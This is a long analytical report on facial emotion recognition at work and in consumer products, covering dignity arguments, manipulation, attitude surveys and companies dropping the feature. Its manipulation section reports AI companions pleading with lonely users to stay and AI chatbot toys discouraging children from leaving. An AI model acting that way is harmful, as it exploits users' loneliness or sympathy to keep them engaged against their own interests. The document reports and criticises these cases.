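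Kim has also tried to build the right into software. The proposed system is penalized whenever it contradicts the user's own report, and it asks the user when it is unsure. In simulations, this cut the rate of contradictions from 32.4% to 14.1%, while the system referred about 70% of decisions to the user. It isn't clear that the design caused the drop, because if the rate counts every decision, referring a random 70% to the user would have cut it to about 10%. Kim sees the frequent questions as a form of respect, and they are, but an employer whose software has to ask staff how they feel seven times out of ten could use a survey instead.

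### Would a human supervisor be any better?

Supervisors already judge people's moods. Some are harsh or prejudiced, and many have favourites. Software applies the same model to everyone and isn't affected by anger, so defenders can fairly ask what staff gain if a company removes the software and supervisors go on judging moods.

People make some of the same mistakes. The worker whose upward gaze the system classified as anger said friends also thought they looked angry while working. People can also keep files on emotions. For example, the employer of another worker interviewed by Roemmich and colleagues kept digital records of emotions observed in its staff. All three dignity arguments apply to people as well as machines, and Hochschild's argument about emotional labour did not depend on machines.

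But employers who buy the software usually keep the supervisor. The teacher's readings went to people who used them to coach and warn her, and such readings give a harsh boss one more thing to criticise. Friends who think someone looks angry can also accept "I'm just working" as an answer, while software may make the same mistake about the same person every day, in every office that installs it.

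Software does have one advantage over a supervisor's judgement, which is that a company can test it. The company can run the same faces through a classifier twice and compare the results for different groups, while a supervisor's impressions leave little trace. That is a reason to prefer software to an unaccountable supervisor if those are the only choices. Companies usually have other options that don't involve scoring faces, such as an appeal to someone else or a second opinion on an appraisal.

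### Whether dignity adds anything

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity "a useless concept" in a 2003 editorial, arguing that in medical ethics it means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy. Much of this section's argument could be made without the word, because the authority argument is largely about autonomy and the object argument is largely about whether people get a say in how their employer treats them.

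The objection to Canon's door is harder to explain in terms of privacy or consent. The door revealed nothing private, and an employee might have accepted it along with the job. Yet it still seems demeaning to make an accountant smile at a printer. A critic could say that the accountant hasn't really agreed, but that objection wouldn't apply to a colleague who truly didn't mind.

Roemmich uses dignity as a minimum that the norms of a particular setting can't override, and draws on the capabilities approach, a theory concerned with what people are actually able to do and be. Such a minimum would be useful in an office where everyone had got used to being monitored, because the monitoring could still be objectionable. Deciding where the minimum lies is hard. One employee may find the smiling door humiliating and another may find it funny, and the company can't tell from the word "dignity" which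 of them to listen to, so someone who invokes it still has to explain what the system does to people.

### If the system is accurate, private and agreed to

*FaceValue* (Park, Tang and Chevalier, 2026) describes a tool that is nearly private and consensual. It analyses the user's face during video meetings and draws comic-style hints on their own picture, such as a green outline for a smile or a popping vein for an angry look. Only the user sees the hints, and the software runs on their computer and keeps no log. Thirteen people, mostly students and researchers, each used it in five meetings.

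The object and authority arguments have little force here. Nobody used the readings to manage the users, and the users could dismiss a reading that seemed wrong. One user, whose expression tended to be read as negative when they were thinking, stopped looking at the hints for a while when they didn't fit. Another called the tool a gauge that they could "choose to ignore".

Even so, users adjusted their faces. One saw a warning and decided not to look annoyed, though they weren't necessarily angry. Another put on a more positive expression to avoid seeming neutral. Park and colleagues warn that such feedback may add to emotional labour and put pressure on autistic people to mask. But the pressure came mostly from the people users wanted to impress, not from the tool, since users found it most helpful in interviews and other important meetings, and less relevant with friends and family.

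Suppose the tool were perfectly accurate and an employer offered it to staff who could freely refuse. The objection that it undermines workers' authority over what they feel could still apply, because an employer could use a correct reading to override what someone says about themselves. That objection doesn't apply if only the worker sees the reading, since nobody else can use it to overrule them. Nor does the objection that the tool treats workers as objects, because a manager can't steer people with scores the manager never sees.

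The display argument still applies if the job demands the display, even when the technology is accurate, private and voluntary. For example, a call centre might base pay on sounding cheerful for eight hours and offer workers a headset that alerts only them when their cheerfulness slips. The headset would still help the employer get eight hours of cheerfulness out of them.

Free consent weakens even this objection. Actors agree to display feelings for a living, and few people think that theatres wrong them. The remaining dispute is over how much cheerfulness a job may require and how many hours a day workers can let their faces rest. These are working conditions, which a contract or a labour law could settle but better software can't.

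## Emotion-responsive products: help, influence and manipulation

Outside work, people can often choose whether to use emotion-responsive products. A device may be more useful if it reacts to its user's mood, just as a good human tutor notices when a pupil is confused. But the company behind the device can also use those readings for its own benefit.

### What the products can do for people

A car that detects that its driver is angry could suggest a break or hold back phone calls. The safety case for this is plausible, but weaker than the case for detecting drowsiness, because plenty of angry people drive safely, whereas a driver whose eyes have closed is in immediate danger. Repeated false alarms might also distract calm drivers. To show a benefit, a manufacturer would have to compare crashes or near misses with the feature on and off.

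D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues (2010), in *A Time for Emoting*, tested a tutor rather like Picard's imagined piano teacher. They adapted AutoTutor, a program that teaches through conversation, to respond to boredom, confusion and frustration. In an experiment with 84 learners, the new version did better than the ordinary one only for people who knew little about the subject, and only in the second of two sessions. It monitored posture and conversation as well as the face, so it is unknown how much of the benefit came from reading the face. Slowing down at every frown could also backfire, because people frown when they concentrate.

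A randomised trial by Voss, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) provides evidence that emotion recognition may help autistic children. Some of the 71 children received smart glasses that told them which emotions the software detected on their relatives' faces. They improved more than the other children on a standard measure of social skills, but not significantly more on the trial's three other main measures. Parents rated their children's social skills and knew whether their child had the glasses, which may have made their ratings more generous.

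A blind person could use similar glasses to learn that the person opposite is smiling. Expression detection is enough for this, because the user can work out what the smile means from the conversation, as sighted people do. That avoids most of the reliability problem, though the person opposite may not know that the glasses are analysing them.

Most of the evidence on frustration is about what users like, as in Hong and colleagues' test of an apologising robot. A button marked "this isn't working" would serve many users just as well, so emotion recognition probably adds most for people who can't ask for help or don't think to.

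### When influence becomes manipulation

A seller who knows a customer's mood can time an offer, set a price or word a message for the moment the customer is least likely to resist. Salespeople have always adapted to their customers' moods, so critics need to explain when doing so becomes wrong.

*On manipulation by emotional AI* (Bakir, Laffer and colleagues, 2024) reviews several definitions of manipulation, all of which treat it as undermining people's freedom to make up their own minds. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as covertly exploiting weaknesses in someone's thinking or feelings to steer their decisions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an influence on people's choices manipulative if it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to their capacity for reflection and deliberation".

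Sunstein's definition might cover pretty packaging and background music, depending on how much appeal to reflection counts as "sufficient". The definition from Susser and his co-authors does not easily cover pressure that nobody hides. For example, a companion robot that begs its user not to switch it off is openly playing on the user's pity. Susser and his co-authors could reply that the company's reason for programming the plea is hidden.

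A workable definition of manipulation in emotion-responsive products is steering customers' decisions by exploiting a weakness, such as loneliness or exhaustion. Persuasion gives customers a reason to buy, and good service helps them do something they already want to do.

One way to tell help from manipulation is to ask whether the influence would still work if the product displayed the reason for it at the time. "You look tired, so here is the nearest rest stop" would work just as well, but "You look lonely, so we're offering you the annual subscription tonight" would put most people off. The test doesn't work for young children, who wouldn't understand the explanation, or for adults desperate enough to give in anyway. Disclosure in the terms of service doesn't pass the test, because few customers will remember it when they are deciding. For the same reason, the transparency duties in European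 law can't remove the whole problem.

### The same reading, used two ways

| What the software detects | A use that serves the user | A use that serves the seller |
|---|---|---|
| A driver is upset | The car suggests a break | The car plays an advertisement for comfort food |
| A pupil is frustrated | The tutor explains the step again | The app offers a hint for a fee |
| A customer is angry | The company calls back and fixes the fault | The company gives discounts only to angry customers |
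| A user is lonely | The companion app suggests calling a friend | The companion app pleads with the user to stay |

In each row, the software makes the same inference from the same face, so its accuracy can't explain why one use seems worse than the other. The seller's profit doesn't fully explain it either. If a café pays to appear on the list of rest stops a car shows to tired drivers, the café makes money and the driver still gets a useful suggestion.

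Whether the paid hint helps or exploits pupils depends on what caused their frustration. If the exercise is simply hard, some pupils will be glad of the offer. If the app makes the exercises harder until the pupil looks frustrated, and then charges for a hint, it exploits a weakness it created, and hardly anyone would pay if they were told this.

The discount for angry customers probably isn't manipulation, since they get a better deal and the company doesn't exploit any weakness of theirs. Calm customers can object that it is unfair for them to pay more because they were polite, but that objection would apply equally if staff judged anger from customers' voices. The companion app's plea is the clearest case of manipulation in the table, because it works by making a lonely person feel guilty about leaving.

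A company can also exploit moods without anyone deciding to. If it lets software learn from sales data when to show an offer, and sad people buy more, the software will learn to show offers to sad people. The company would still be responsible, since it chose the goal and could have checked the results.

### Bad readings can still be profitable

Sellers can use even unreliable emotion recognition software to manipulate people, because they can profit from readings that are far too inaccurate for judging an employee.

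Suppose that 10% of an online shop's customers feel low at any given moment. Shown an offer, they buy 4% of the time, compared with 2% for everyone else. If the shop shows 100,000 offers at random moments, it will make

10,000 × 0.04 + 90,000 × 0.02 = 2,200 sales.

Now suppose it shows offers only to people whom its software flags as low, and that the software catches 40% of low moods but also wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. Only about 18% of the flags would be right. The same number of offers would produce roughly

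18,200 × 0.04 + 81,800 × 0.02 = 2,364 sales.

The shop's total sales rise by about 7%, even though the software is wrong about more than four in five of the people it flags. Sales to people who feel low rise by 82%, from 400 to 728.

The crucial assumption is that low moods make people buy more. If they made people buy less, the shop would do better to leave those customers alone. The effect may well be different for a takeaway meal than for a car.

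### What people in Britain fear

Bakir and colleagues held ten online focus groups in 2021, with 46 people in total. Three groups were for adults aged 18 to 34, three for older people, two for disabled people and two for people from ethnic minorities. A moderator took each group through a fictional story in which the main character came across emotion-reading technology in everyday settings, including a hire car, a music service and a bus station. In most settings, participants made a simple choice about the technology, then saw a fairly good outcome and a less good one.

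Participants repeatedly raised manipulation in two of the settings, although the researchers weren't specifically asking about it. One was a Facebook feed containing a deepfake (a realistic fake video) of the broadcaster David Attenborough. The other was a toy dinosaur that detected a child's speech and facial expressions and responded with roars, grunts and coos. Some people liked the toy, and one thought it would be a "decent substitute" when parents were busy. Another participant, Ron, suspected that it would detect a child stumbling over words so that the company could sell the parents a remedy.

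From these discussions, Bakir and colleagues distinguish two kinds of manipulation. In the first, a company secretly uses emotion profiling to exploit people's weaknesses. Participants feared this from both the toy and the feed. In the second, profiling damages people's ability to think rationally. This came up only for the feed, where one woman said her aunt, a nurse, had refused a COVID vaccine because of what she read on Facebook. The first kind fits the definition above, but the second is harder to blame on emotion profiling, because a false post can mislead people whether or not anyone has profiled their feelings.

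The researchers then commissioned a survey of 2,068 UK adults in the summer of 2022. It described a toy that inferred emotion from a child's tone of voice, not the face, and would try to cheer up a sad child. As a source of fun, 38% were comfortable with the toy, 34% were uncomfortable and 28% didn't know. But 68% were concerned about where the emotion data would go and who could use it, such as advertisers trying to sell the child more toys, and 63% were concerned about what the toy might say or advise the child to do. Concern about the data was more common among people aged 75 and over (79%) than among those aged 18 to 24 (67%).

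The question behind the 68% combined several worries, a weakness Bakir and colleagues acknowledge, so the figure doesn't show how many people fear manipulation. When asked separately about using deepfakes and automated accounts to promote political and social causes, 59% were uncomfortable and 19% were comfortable. These tools can spread emotional messages without reading anyone's emotions.

### What the Dutch regulator found

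According to Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority examined emotion recognition in customer service, wearables such as smartwatches, and the language models behind chatbots. It did so in the fifth edition of its report on AI and algorithms, published on 15 July 2025.

According to Security Management, a Dutch trade publication, the Dutch privacy regulator found that it wasn't always clear how the systems recognised emotions or whether the results were reliable. People didn't always know that a company was using emotion recognition or what data it used. The regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, pointed out that a high heart rate isn't always a sign of fear and a loud voice isn't always a sign of anger. The regulator called the technology "dubious and risky", in the words of MLex's *Using AI for emotion recognition is ‘risky,’ Dutch privacy regulator warns*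 (2025), and warned of discrimination and a loss of autonomy. Wolfsen thought society should decide democratically whether to allow it.

These findings are mainly about unreliability and secrecy, and the reported loss of autonomy is a risk, not a documented case. But secrecy makes manipulation easier, because a caller who doesn't know that software has rated them as anxious can't take that into account when the agent makes an offer.

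Even an accurate reading of a user's emotions helps only if the product responds sensibly. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested chatbot apps for friendship and mental health and found that they hardly ever referred users in a crisis to official sources of help.

### How much manipulation has anyone shown?

Shops can already buy cameras that measure shoppers' moods. In *Cracking the retail conversion code* (2026), Solution House Software, the South African company behind FaceCamAlert, advertises cameras that measure the age, gender and "emotional response (mood)" of shoppers entering a store during a campaign. A retailer can use the results to judge a window display. This is the vendor's own marketing, and it describes measuring audiences, not choosing offers for individual shoppers based on their mood.

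A later press release, Solution House Software's *From insight to action* (2026), calls the system that measures shoppers "anonymous". But the same camera also checks faces against shoplifting watchlists, so a shop could probably use the equipment to link moods to individuals. The company's marketing does not show that any shop has done this.

In advertising, the evidence is more indirect. MediaPost's *Meta Patent Tracks Emotions, Could Impact Ads* (2026) describes a device that would analyse people's words, tone, pauses and breathing. According to Bakir and colleagues, Amazon's patents describe voice assistants that use emotion to tailor services, advertisements and products. Both companies would be analysing voices, and companies patent many things they never build. MediaPost's *AI Tool Uses Human Emotion To Predict Ad Outcomes* (2026) describes a product that predicts how people will respond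 to an advertisement, which doesn't require reading the emotions of the people who later see it.

In the most serious recent allegation of emotional targeting, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that the company identified when teenagers felt worthless or helpless and shared this with advertisers. Meta, Facebook's parent company, disputed her testimony. The allegation doesn't involve faces either, and if it is true, a company with enough data on what people do online has little need for a camera to detect their emotions.

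The closest thing to manipulation that outsiders have observed is in toys. The US consumer group PIRG tested four toys containing AI chatbots, and some acted dismayed when the tester had to leave, according to NYPIRG's *Trouble in Toyland* (2025). Two at times discouraged testers from leaving, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). This exploits a child's sympathy, and children may be easy targets. Rachel Franz of the advocacy group Fairplay warned of "false trust and friendship" in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). But a toy can behave this way without reading a child's face, by reacting to the word "goodbye".

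It is less clear what toy companies do with emotion data. The robot maker Miko warned customers that it "may share some data" with advertising partners, The National (2025) reported. Gadget Review's *AI Toys Are Teaching Kids About Sex and Chinese Politics* reports that the privacy policy for one Miko robot lets the company keep data on children's faces, voices and emotional states for three years and share it with partners. The policy permits this but does not show that Miko has done it. In February 2026, US senators wrote to Miko's chief executive to ask for more information and raise concerns about companies profiting from children's data (Senator Blackburn's office, 2026).

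Smart glasses could in principle analyse everyone their wearer meets. The Dutch privacy authority tested six models with AI cameras and advised consumers in November 2026 not to buy them. *Dutch Privacy Watchdog Tells Consumers Not to Buy AI Smart Glasses* (Faisal, 2026) describes problems including secret filming and dangerous advice in emergencies, but does not list using people's emotions to sell them things.

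Retailers can buy tools that measure shoppers' moods, and some toys discourage children from leaving. But there doesn't seem to be a well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of a seller reading an individual's mood from their face and timing an offer to it. The fear that sellers do this is based on patents, marketing and privacy policies. The lack of cases is only weak reassurance, because the customer would see an ordinary offer and couldn't know why it appeared at that moment.

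Bakir and colleagues conclude that nobody knows whether profiling emotions from faces, voices or other bodily signals can manipulate people in practice, because so few studies have tested it. They describe studies run with Meta around the 2020 US election, in which changing people's social media feeds for three months had large effects on what they did online but no measurable effect on their political attitudes. But political opinions late in a campaign may be much harder to shift than a midnight decision to buy something.

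A seller could test whether apparent sadness makes customers more likely to accept an offer by showing the same offer to some customers at random moments and to others when they appear sad. Companies routinely run similar experiments on prices and page layouts. A regulator that suspected emotional targeting could start by asking for the results of any such tests.

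## What workers, applicants and the public say about it

Most people don't know that emotion AI exists, according to Georgia Tech, so surveys about it mainly record first reactions to a description. Reactions to its use at work are mostly unfavourable. The surveys can show whether the people who would be scored share the objections and which uses bother them most, but not whether the objections are right.

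Much of the American research comes from Nazanin Andalibi's group at the University of Michigan. Andalibi wants the United States to regulate emotion AI, but that is no reason to distrust the data. A bigger limitation is that two of the group's main papers use the same survey, so counting publications overstates the amount of independent evidence.

### Eleven settings

Andalibi and Alexis Shore Ingber asked nearly 600 people in the United States how comfortable they were with emotion AI in 11 settings, including workplaces, job interviews, healthcare, cars, border control and children's toys. Comfort was low in all 11 and highest in healthcare, according to *Feeling unheard* (2025), a news release from the University of Michigan School of Information. People were somewhat more comfortable with software that detects happiness and surprise, perhaps because they rarely need to hide those feelings.

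The release begins by reporting that minorities and disabled people are less comfortable with the technology, but later reports that people of colour were generally more comfortable with it than white people, except in public spaces and job interviews. Border control wasn't an exception, although it also involves a stranger with some power making a quick judgement, so that doesn't by itself explain the two exceptions.

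A companion paper, *Distinguishing Emotion AI*, examined how people feel about software using different kinds of data and about who receives the results. The available figures come from Own Your AI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a commercial summary that is a weaker source than the paper itself. Facial expressions scored 5.44 out of 7 for sensitivity, fourth among 11 kinds of data. Precise location scored highest, at 5.68, and general information about a person's surroundings scored lowest, at 4.78. If those figures are right, people regard facial expressions as sensitive, but not unusually so compared with other data. People were most concerned about data brokers, future employers and governments receiving the results.

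### The same reading, sent to a boss or a doctor

*Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, by Roemmich and Andalibi, reports a more detailed experiment that varied the recipient, the data and the purpose separately. Each participant rated 56 short scenarios from 0 (very uncomfortable) to 100 (very comfortable). In each scenario, an employer or a healthcare provider used "a computer program" to detect the participant's emotional states, either from their facial expressions or from what they said and wrote, for one of 14 purposes.

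Participants were told to assume that they had consented and that the recipient wouldn't normally share the information but could keep it for as long as the law allowed. One sample had 300 American adults, balanced by age, sex and race, who took part in October 2021. The other, recruited over the following winter, had 385 people who were of colour, were trans or non-binary, or had experience of mental illness.

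The representative sample's average comfort was 32.5 when the employer received the reading and 49.7 when the healthcare provider did. The table breaks these averages down for eight of the purposes, averaging the two kinds of data. Its figures are calculated from the study's overall averages and its estimates of how much each purpose raised or lowered comfort.

| Purpose | Employer | Healthcare provider |
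|---|---|---|
| Spotting people who may harm others | 38 | 52 |
| Sharing the information with academic researchers | 35 | 50 |
| Estimating a group's mental health, not an individual's | 34 | 48 |
| Developing a therapy chatbot | 33 | 44 |
| Diagnosing neurological disorders earlier | 32 | 54 |
| Gaining insight into people's wellbeing | 31 | 52 |
| Assessing work performance (employer) or overall health (provider) | 30 | 50 |
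| Inferring an individual's mental health | 28 | 47 |

Across all 14 purposes, people rated the most acceptable use at work below the least acceptable use in healthcare. They were more willing to let a doctor use information about their emotions to build a chatbot than to let an employer use it to prevent violence.

The purpose made some difference at work. Estimating the mental health of a group scored six points higher than doing it for individuals, so people seem to value the protection of being averaged into a group. But "wellbeing" scored only about a point higher than assessing performance, which could be chance. Presenting emotion monitoring as a wellbeing programme probably won't reassure many people.

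Using speech or text instead of the face raised average comfort by 2.7 points at work and 4.1 in healthcare. The difference is small, but it is too consistent to be chance, and it also appeared in the second sample. Most of people's discomfort with an employer reading their face also applies to an employer reading their speech or text. The study combined speech and text to keep the survey short, so its results can't separate the two.

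### What this means for contextual integrity

These results support the central idea of contextual integrity, that the same information can be acceptable in one setting and not in another. Comfort differed by 17 points between the doctor and the boss, even though the emotional states, the promise of confidentiality and the assumed consent were the same throughout.

One of the two gaps Roemmich and Andalibi identify in the theory is that purpose isn't among the five features it uses to describe a flow of information. Since purpose affected the ratings, they argue for adding it as a sixth. That seems right, and the addition fits the theory. Engelmann and Nissenbaum already take purpose into account when they discuss inferences, and the gap between the most and least acceptable purposes at work was about 10 points, well below the 17 between the settings.

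Roemmich and Andalibi worry that established norms reflect the views of dominant groups and overlook people with more to lose. In their summary of the study, they write that marginalised participants "consistently reported heightened privacy concerns". The average ratings don't show this. The second sample's average comfort was 32.6 at work and 50.0 in healthcare, almost identical to the representative sample's.

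People disagreed a great deal in their ratings, which is a different problem for a theory that relies on shared norms. About 70% of the variation in comfort was between people, and the rest was between scenarios rated by the same person. Knowing who was answering would therefore help more in predicting a rating than knowing which scenario they had read.

Trust was one of the best predictors of comfort with the technology. At work, people who scored 50 points higher on a 100-point scale of trust in their employer with sensitive information were about 27 points more comfortable on average. General concern about privacy predicted almost nothing once the analysis took trust and the other factors into account. People seem to be judging their own employer more than the technology. Still, trust might be partly a result of comfort, or both might reflect a cheerful temperament.

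Comfort is an imperfect measure of whether people think something is proper. Someone can dread a dental examination without thinking the dentist is doing anything wrong, and a person with nothing to hide may be comfortable with a practice they consider unfair to others. Roemmich and Andalibi considered asking people whether the technology was appropriate or whether they would be willing to use it, but chose to ask about comfort, partly because workers and patients may have little real choice about using it.

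The experiment also cannot show whether consent makes a difference, because no participant rated a version without it. Comfort at work was low even with consent assumed, but it might have been lower still without consent. Some participants may also have imagined signing a consent form because they needed the job.

### Groups that are more comfortable

Some people of colour and some people with mental illness were more comfortable with emotion AI, although critics often argue that it will hurt these groups most.

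In the second sample, Black participants were about seven points more comfortable than white participants, both at work and in healthcare, after allowing for trust, education and other factors. In the representative sample, the gap was 11 points in healthcare and six at work, although the gap at work could be due to chance. Asian participants in the second sample were eight points less comfortable than white participants at work, which is a good reason not to treat "people of colour" as one group.

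Some other differences appeared in only one sample. In the representative sample, people being treated for mental illness were six points more comfortable with emotion recognition at work, but in the second sample they were no more comfortable than others. Trans and non-binary participants in the second sample were 15 points less comfortable with it in healthcare. The representative sample included only six trans and non-binary people, too few to check the result.

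Of the study's 36 comparisons of this kind, seven were statistically significant, when about two would be expected by chance alone. The greater comfort of Black participants is the most convincing result, because it accounts for three of the seven and fits the pattern UMSI reports from the later survey.

There are at least two explanations for this. Roemmich and Andalibi cite research suggesting that people who have always lived with more surveillance may become resigned to it and underestimate the risks. A more hopeful possibility is that people who have had prejudiced managers expect software to be fairer. Neither survey tested these explanations against each other. One of the 14 purposes was to avoid the subjectivity of surveys and managers' observations, and on average it did no better than general wellbeing insights, which is weak evidence against the hopeful explanation. But the average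 could hide enthusiasm among people who have experienced prejudice at work.

Age seems to matter more outside the United States. McStay's 2015 survey in the UK found that people aged 18 to 24 were much less likely to reject emotion detection outright, while Roemmich and Andalibi tested age as a predictor in their US survey and left it out of their final model. But the British survey also covered advertisements that respond to faces, so younger people may simply be more relaxed about advertising. In another survey, which Roemmich and colleagues summarise, Mantello and co-authors found that job seekers had negative attitudes to emotion AI at work, influenced by their cultural background.

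### Masking, anxiety and refusal

In *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues analysed written answers from 395 people who had taken the same survey. After rating the scenarios, participants described any benefits and concerns they associated with emotion AI at work. Their answers can show what they think would happen to them, which ratings can't.

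About 32% saw no benefit to themselves, even though they had just read scenarios that mostly implied one. The rest didn't dismiss the technology entirely. Some thought it could improve their wellbeing, performance or working environment, or make decisions about them less biased. Corvite and colleagues judge that the risks people described outweighed these benefits, but the questions invited people to list both, so a long list of worries was likely.

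Of those who saw no benefit, 71.7% belonged to a marginalised group. This suggests that such groups are more sceptical only if they made up a smaller share of all 395 respondents. Their share could have been about as high, because the researchers deliberately added people from these groups, and even in the representative sample, 39% had experience of mental illness and 34% weren't white.

Some participants expected to conform to emotion AI by displaying the feelings it seemed to require. Others expected to refuse it, for example by quitting. Many people who say in a survey that they would quit would probably stay if they had rent to pay. Conforming is probably more common in practice, because it requires less sacrifice and is easier to hide.

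*Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (2025), Andalibi's article in the magazine *Interactions*, describes how emotion AI could go wrong for employers. Vendors promise better performance and wellbeing, but workers said that monitoring would make them anxious and distract them, because they would be trying to get the system to read them favourably, and that managing their feelings all day would wear them out. The article says workers "report" these effects, but the survey's scenarios were hypothetical, so this is mostly evidence of what people expect.

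Six of the 15 workers in the earlier interviews, including the teacher and the customer service worker whose accounts bear on emotional labour, knew that their employers used emotion AI on them. For the other nine, the interviewers started from monitoring that already existed at their workplaces. Someone whose office had cameras, for instance, imagined that the cameras could also detect emotions. The interviews lasted about 90 minutes, and the interviewers avoided the words "AI", "surveillance" and "mental health" unless the worker used them first, which makes it less likely that they prompted the objections.

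The interviewees saw emotion AI as a deep violation of privacy and described masking partly as a defence against it. Roemmich and colleagues list possible harms, including damage to workers' mental health, reputations and relationships, and note that the burden of masking may fall unequally by gender and race. Fifteen interviews can show that such experiences occur and what they are like, but not how common they are. People with strong feelings about monitoring may also be more willing to take part in a 90-minute interview about it.

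Job applicants described similar pressure. Pyle, Roemmich and Andalibi (2024) interviewed 14 American job seekers who had been through interviews that used emotion AI, such as recorded video interviews with no interviewer present. According to Interactions, they worried that inaccurate readings would keep them from getting jobs, that companies would sell or leak the results, and that women would have to smile more than men to score well. Some felt they had to show emotions in ways that seemed unnatural but might raise their scores. They appreciated only being able to interview remotely and at a time that suited them, neither of which requires emotion AI.

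These applicants experienced the interviews firsthand, so their reports are more reliable on what the interview felt like than on what the software did. They were in a poor position to judge the software's accuracy, because a rejected applicant can rarely tell whether a low emotion score caused the rejection or another candidate was better.

Masking is also a practical problem for the employer. If staff expect a low mood score to count against them, those who are struggling have the strongest reason to look cheerful. The software would then miss the people a wellbeing programme most needs to find, even if it read unguarded faces accurately.

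*Towards Accounting for the Human in Emotion Recognition Technologies*, a poster from a project that interviewed people about emotion AI, reports that people found even accurate inferences uncomfortable and saw them as a threat to their agency. They seemed to want some ambiguity about what they felt. Andalibi argues in a 2024 article that even accurate software would reduce workers' privacy and add to their emotional labour.

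### How far to trust the answers

Attitudes to an unfamiliar technology depend heavily on how a survey describes it. Roemmich and Andalibi avoided mentioning possible harms, and many of the purposes they described assumed that the software works, such as diagnosing illnesses "earlier than otherwise possible". Participants might have been less comfortable if they had known how poorly facial readings match people's own reports. Framing also mattered in the British survey of emotion-reading toys, where people reacted much better to the toy as a source of fun than to its collection of data.

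The low ratings probably stem partly from an objection to having emotions inferred, as well as a dislike of being monitored. In a pilot with 25 people, participants' written explanations suggested that they were reacting specifically to the inference of emotions. Roemmich and colleagues also describe a survey on video analytics by Zhang and co-authors, in which people were more uncomfortable with cameras that detect employees' mood to predict productivity than with the survey's average scenario.

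Studies of the "privacy paradox" find that people say they care about privacy and then act as if they don't. This is a good reason to be wary of predicting behaviour from surveys. It is a weaker reason to discount objections to monitoring at work, because an employee who accepts a camera may have had no better option, in which case accepting it reveals little about what they want.

People's comfort or discomfort with a system doesn't prove that it is safe or harmful. Many technologies that made people uneasy turned out to be harmless, and staff who dread a mood monitor might stop noticing it after a month. Other employees may feel fine about a system because nobody has explained that it builds up a record over a year or that a manager can see it.

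Researchers could test the claim that monitoring makes people anxious or hurts their work. Some other objections, such as the one based on emotional privacy, don't depend on proving such harm.

None of these surveys and interviews measured people's stress or performance while software scored their emotions. An experiment could randomly assign people to do the same job, such as answering customer enquiries, with no camera, with a camera that only records, or with a camera that they know is scoring their emotions. Researchers could measure errors, speed, heart rate and how tired people felt afterwards. Comparing the second and third groups would separate the effect of emotion recognition from the effect of being filmed.

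By a standard rule of thumb, such an experiment would need about 16/*d*² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations. Detecting a moderate effect of half a standard deviation would take 64 people per group, and a small effect of a fifth would take 400. The experiment should also run for several weeks, to show whether people get used to the scoring or become worn out by it. The scores would need to have consequences, such as a small bonus, because people have little reason to mask their feelings from software that can't affect them.

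## Why companies withdrew emotion reading, and where its use grows

Between 2020 and 2022, several well-known companies stopped offering emotion recognition or decided not to expand it. These decisions alone don't show that ethical objections slowed the technology's spread, because uptake may not have been slow, or may have been slow for other reasons. There don't seem to be reliable figures on how many employers or shops use facial emotion recognition, so the best evidence is what companies dropped, what they still sell and the reasons they gave.

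### HireVue stops scoring faces

HireVue sells software that records job interviews on video and can score them automatically. Until 2020, the software used applicants' facial expressions, along with other data such as their words, to predict how well they would do the job and to rate traits like dependability, but it didn't report their moods.

In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection regulator. HireVue claimed its tools could measure qualities such as "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes". EPIC argued that the tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias, and HireVue later gave up facial analysis (EPIC, 2021).

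HireVue had stopped using facial analysis in March 2020, according to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*. In a press release the following January, HireVue (2021) said language analysis had improved so much that visual analysis "no longer significantly added value". The release didn't mention the complaint, and it covered only "new assessments", so some employers may have kept the old kind for a while.

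Kevin Parker, HireVue's chief executive, was franker with journalists, acknowledging that the public outcry had played a part in the company's decision to drop facial analysis. He said that the feature "was adding some value for customers, but it wasn't worth the concern", according to WIRED's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021). HireVue's chief data scientist told Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, that nonverbal data usually contributed only about 0.25% of a model's predictive power, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact.

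So Parker was weighing a small benefit against a lot of trouble with critics, and we can't tell from his remarks what he would have done if the benefit had been large. WIRED reported that HireVue went on analysing applicants' intonation, which suggests that the controversy did matter. If the "nonverbal data" included intonation, then facial analysis and intonation both added little, and HireVue dropped the one that people were complaining about.

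### What Google and Microsoft gave up

In 2020 a panel of more than a dozen senior Google executives and engineers privately decided to hold back new services for reading emotion, according to a Reuters story in Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021). Jen Gennai, who led Google's Responsible Innovation team, said one reason was that people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings. In 2021 another Google committee began reviewing an existing service, which the company had released in 2015 to sort photos of people by joy, sorrow, anger and surprise.

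This account comes from the companies' own ethics staff, who had an interest in showing that their committees worked. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters it wasn't realistic to expect such committees to become transparent and independent. But one of Google's committees unanimously rejected a project to assess people's creditworthiness because the software might repeat past discrimination, even though Google's cloud unit thought the market could be worth billions of dollars a year. That project didn't involve emotion recognition, but it shows that ethical concerns could stop a product that Google expected to be profitable.

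Microsoft's Face service let developers submit a photograph and get back a description of the face, including an emotion. In June 2022, Microsoft (2022) announced that it would retire the emotion feature because experts don't agree on what "emotions" are, inferences from faces don't carry over well between uses, regions and groups of people, and the capability raises heightened privacy concerns. In a second post, *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, Microsoft added that customers could misuse such predictions to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. New customers lost access immediately, and existing ones had until 30 June 2023.

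When Microsoft retired emotion reading, it also retired its estimates of gender, age, hair, makeup and smiles. Doubts about the science of emotion can't explain why it retired all of these, even smile detection. Concern about misuse is a better explanation.

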